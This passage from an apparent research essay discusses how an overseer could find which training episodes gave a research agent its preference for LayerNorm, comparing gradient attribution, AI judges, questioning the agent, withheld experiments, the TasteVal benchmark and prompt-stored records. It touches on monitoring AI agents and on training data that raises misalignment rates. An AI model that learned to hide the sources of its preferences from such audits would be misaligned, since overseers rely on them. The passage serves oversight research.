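| The probability of each sampled token | To reweight the recorded run for a changed agent |
| Random seeds for sampling, training and experiments | To separate an episode's effect from chance |
| The code changes, and versions of the training, evaluation and code-writing software | To repeat an experiment exactly and look for bugs |

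For the nanoGPT run, this would take roughly 210 gigabytes with the adapter size assumed earlier. Nearly all of that is the weights and the optimizer's averages, since the text and probabilities fit in less than one gigabyte.

An archive of experiments can easily miss the failures. In the system Si and colleagues describe, the worker uploads the idea, the code change and the logs when an experiment succeeds, and halts when it fails, so an archive of those uploads alone would not include the crashes.

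An overseer should store the code as well as the idea. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two models implement the same 66 ideas. The results were nearly the same for 58 of them, but some vague ideas led to different experiments. On the mathematics task of Si and colleagues, 84% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran when the same model implemented them, compared with 42% when GPT-5 did. If an overseer had only the ideas and used a newer model to write the code, many experiments that originally crashed could therefore succeed.

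### Reading the logs

The simplest alternative to attribution is to have a language model read the episodes and judge which ones taught the preference. Wang and colleagues paid about $0.39 per prediction when Claude Opus 5 read long lists of past experiments. At that price, judging all 8,832 episodes would cost about $3,500, but the actual cost should be much lower because a single episode is shorter than those lists.

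Comparisons between AI judges and gradient methods have produced opposite results. Rosser and Lee's AI judge was much better than EK-FAC at picking harmful examples out of a mixture. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, every example was bad advice, and the task was to find the examples that mattered most. An AI judge scored them on traits such as wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these scores changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by EK-FAC.

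They also mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly and much better than EK-FAC did. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard, so recognizing bad examples is evidently a different task from predicting their effect.

The nanoGPT log resembles the dataset made up entirely of bad advice, because thousands of its episodes openly propose LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging. A judge could find these episodes easily but would have little basis for ranking them. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models. On one dataset, the scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and on two others some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to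 0.85. So what an example teaches depends partly on the model that learns from it, and a judge cannot see this from the text. An overseer should therefore compute gradients on the agent itself, not on a convenient substitute.

More careful reading doesn't help much when the text barely shows the trait. Conmy trained a Qwen model on 20,000 responses from a Gemma model prone to expressing distress. After a judge filtered out 1,011 responses with any visible negative emotion, the trained model still scored 0.68 on a ten-point distress scale. Combining several passes by the judge nearly doubled the number removed, but the score fell only to 0.63.

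Gradient methods are not always worth the extra computation either. Kowal and colleagues found that simply comparing activations was often enough when the training data resembled the test questions, and that gradient methods did best when the two were very different. It makes sense to start with a judge to find the obvious candidates, then use gradients to rank them and look for influential episodes the judge missed.

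### Asking the agent

Asking the agent why it favours LayerNorm is easy, but the agent is in a poor position to know because its prompt contained no record of its earlier experiments. It may give a sound technical argument for LayerNorm that it learned before the run and that did not contribute to the increase from 40% to 93%.

The agent's answer can still suggest a test. If the agent says it prefers ideas that are easy to implement, the overseer can tell it that an expert will implement every proposal, then have it generate another 128. If LayerNorm becomes much less common in the proposals, the stated reason probably affects the agent's choices. If nothing changes, the preference may be a habit that no longer depends on that reason. The test does not show which episodes caused the preference.

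The overseer could also ask the agent for a forecast and check it with an experiment. Bansal and colleagues asked five frontier models to predict how much an idea would change a solution's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of ideas, but its predictions and the actual changes shared only about half of their variance. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. If the nanoGPT agent forecast larger gains for alternatives but kept proposing LayerNorm, its proposals would evidently not follow its performance estimates. It might still be trying to avoid crashes, so the overseer should also ask it to estimate the chance of failure.

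### Withholding a class of experiments

A laboratory can also train a second agent without one class of experiment, such as those with LayerNorm, and see whether the preference still develops. This is similar to verification by removal but needs no attribution, because the overseer picks the class in advance. Training the second agent gives direct causal evidence about that class, including its effect on which experiments the agent runs next. It can't show which experiments within the class mattered, and each run takes as much compute as collecting all the data again.

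For LayerNorm, the most informative version would let the agent propose and test the technique but skip the updates from those episodes. If LayerNorm still became more common, the cause must lie in other episodes, and the first to check would be those in which rival ideas crashed. Preventing the agent from proposing LayerNorm at all would change the composition of every group, making it harder to test whether those crashes were the cause. The laboratory could try a replay first for about $25, then pay for new experiments if the result was interesting.

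### Testing the preference on new experiments

An overseer often cares more about whether to follow a preference than about where it came from. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests the quality of a model's choices directly. The model designs experiments for eight research tasks and interprets the results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

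The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The expert baseline for each task was the best attempt among at least two people with relevant research experience. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the code-writing model and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for the human experts.

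Comparing the trained nanoGPT agent with the original Qwen3-30B on tasks like these would show whether learning from its experiments made the agent's choices better or worse. Six attempts at each of eight tasks would cost about $13,500 per model if each attempt cost as much as Opus 5.5's did. This would test the agent's judgment as a whole. To test its preference for LayerNorm specifically, an overseer would need to compare LayerNorm with its alternatives on new projects.

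The tasks can also be scored quickly and reliably, which real research often can't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant.

*TasteVal* also gives a reason to worry about lucky results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. An agent with the same habit would base later choices on lucky results, and if developers trained it on them, luck would affect its weights too.

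### Experience kept in the prompt

A laboratory can avoid much of the attribution problem by storing experience as text instead of training on it. Wang and colleagues collected records of 2,653 experiments from nine research environments. The experiments had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours to run, and each record describes the setup, the code change and the result. They gave Claude Opus 5 a list of records and a proposed experiment, and asked it to predict the gain, without changing the model's weights.

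They measured how well the predicted ranking of new experiments matched the actual ranking. With records from the same environment, the average rank correlation over five environments rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other environments raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73 over five targets. Across 13 language models in one environment, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

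The records also improved the choice of experiments. The model picked three of 16 candidates, and the regret was the gap between the best gain available and the best gain among its picks. In an environment based on Qwen3, records from the other environments reduced the regret by 78%, from 0.00094 to 0.00021 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This improvement was only about a seventh of the standard deviation between repeated runs of the unmodified Qwen3 setup, which was about 0.005. The average regret across all five target environments fell by 52%, though it rose slightly in one.

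An overseer can find out which records a prediction depends on by deleting a record, asking the same question again and comparing the answers. This measures the leave-one-out effect directly, without gradients, a Hessian or retraining. The overseer only has to delete text, whereas Dai and Gifford had to design special image generators to make removal this clean.

In one environment the model read 320 records, so testing each record's effect on one prediction would cost about $126. The predictions aren't exactly reproducible because they come from a commercial service. Repeating each test ten times would separate most real effects from chance, but would raise the cost to about $1,260. The overseer could also delete records in groups, which is necessary when several contain nearly the same information.

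If the agent used the records to choose later experiments, deleting one record and keeping the later ones is only a replay. A recollection would let the agent choose again from that point. In Wang and colleagues' test of repeated selection, the model chose three experiments in each of eight rounds, and all the candidates already had measured results. An overseer could therefore delete an initial record and repeat all eight rounds without running any new experiments. Scoring every available candidate again in each round would take 492 predictions and cost a little under $200. This only works because the list of candidates is fixed, and an agent that invents its own experiments would propose some that nobody has run.

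Deleting a record also doesn't remove what the agent has copied elsewhere, such as a summary in its notes, or anything the model learned in training. Claude Opus 5 ranked experiments fairly well before it saw any records, and deletion can't show where that ability came from. It also can't show where the nanoGPT agent's preference for LayerNorm came from, because that agent's prompt never contained any records.
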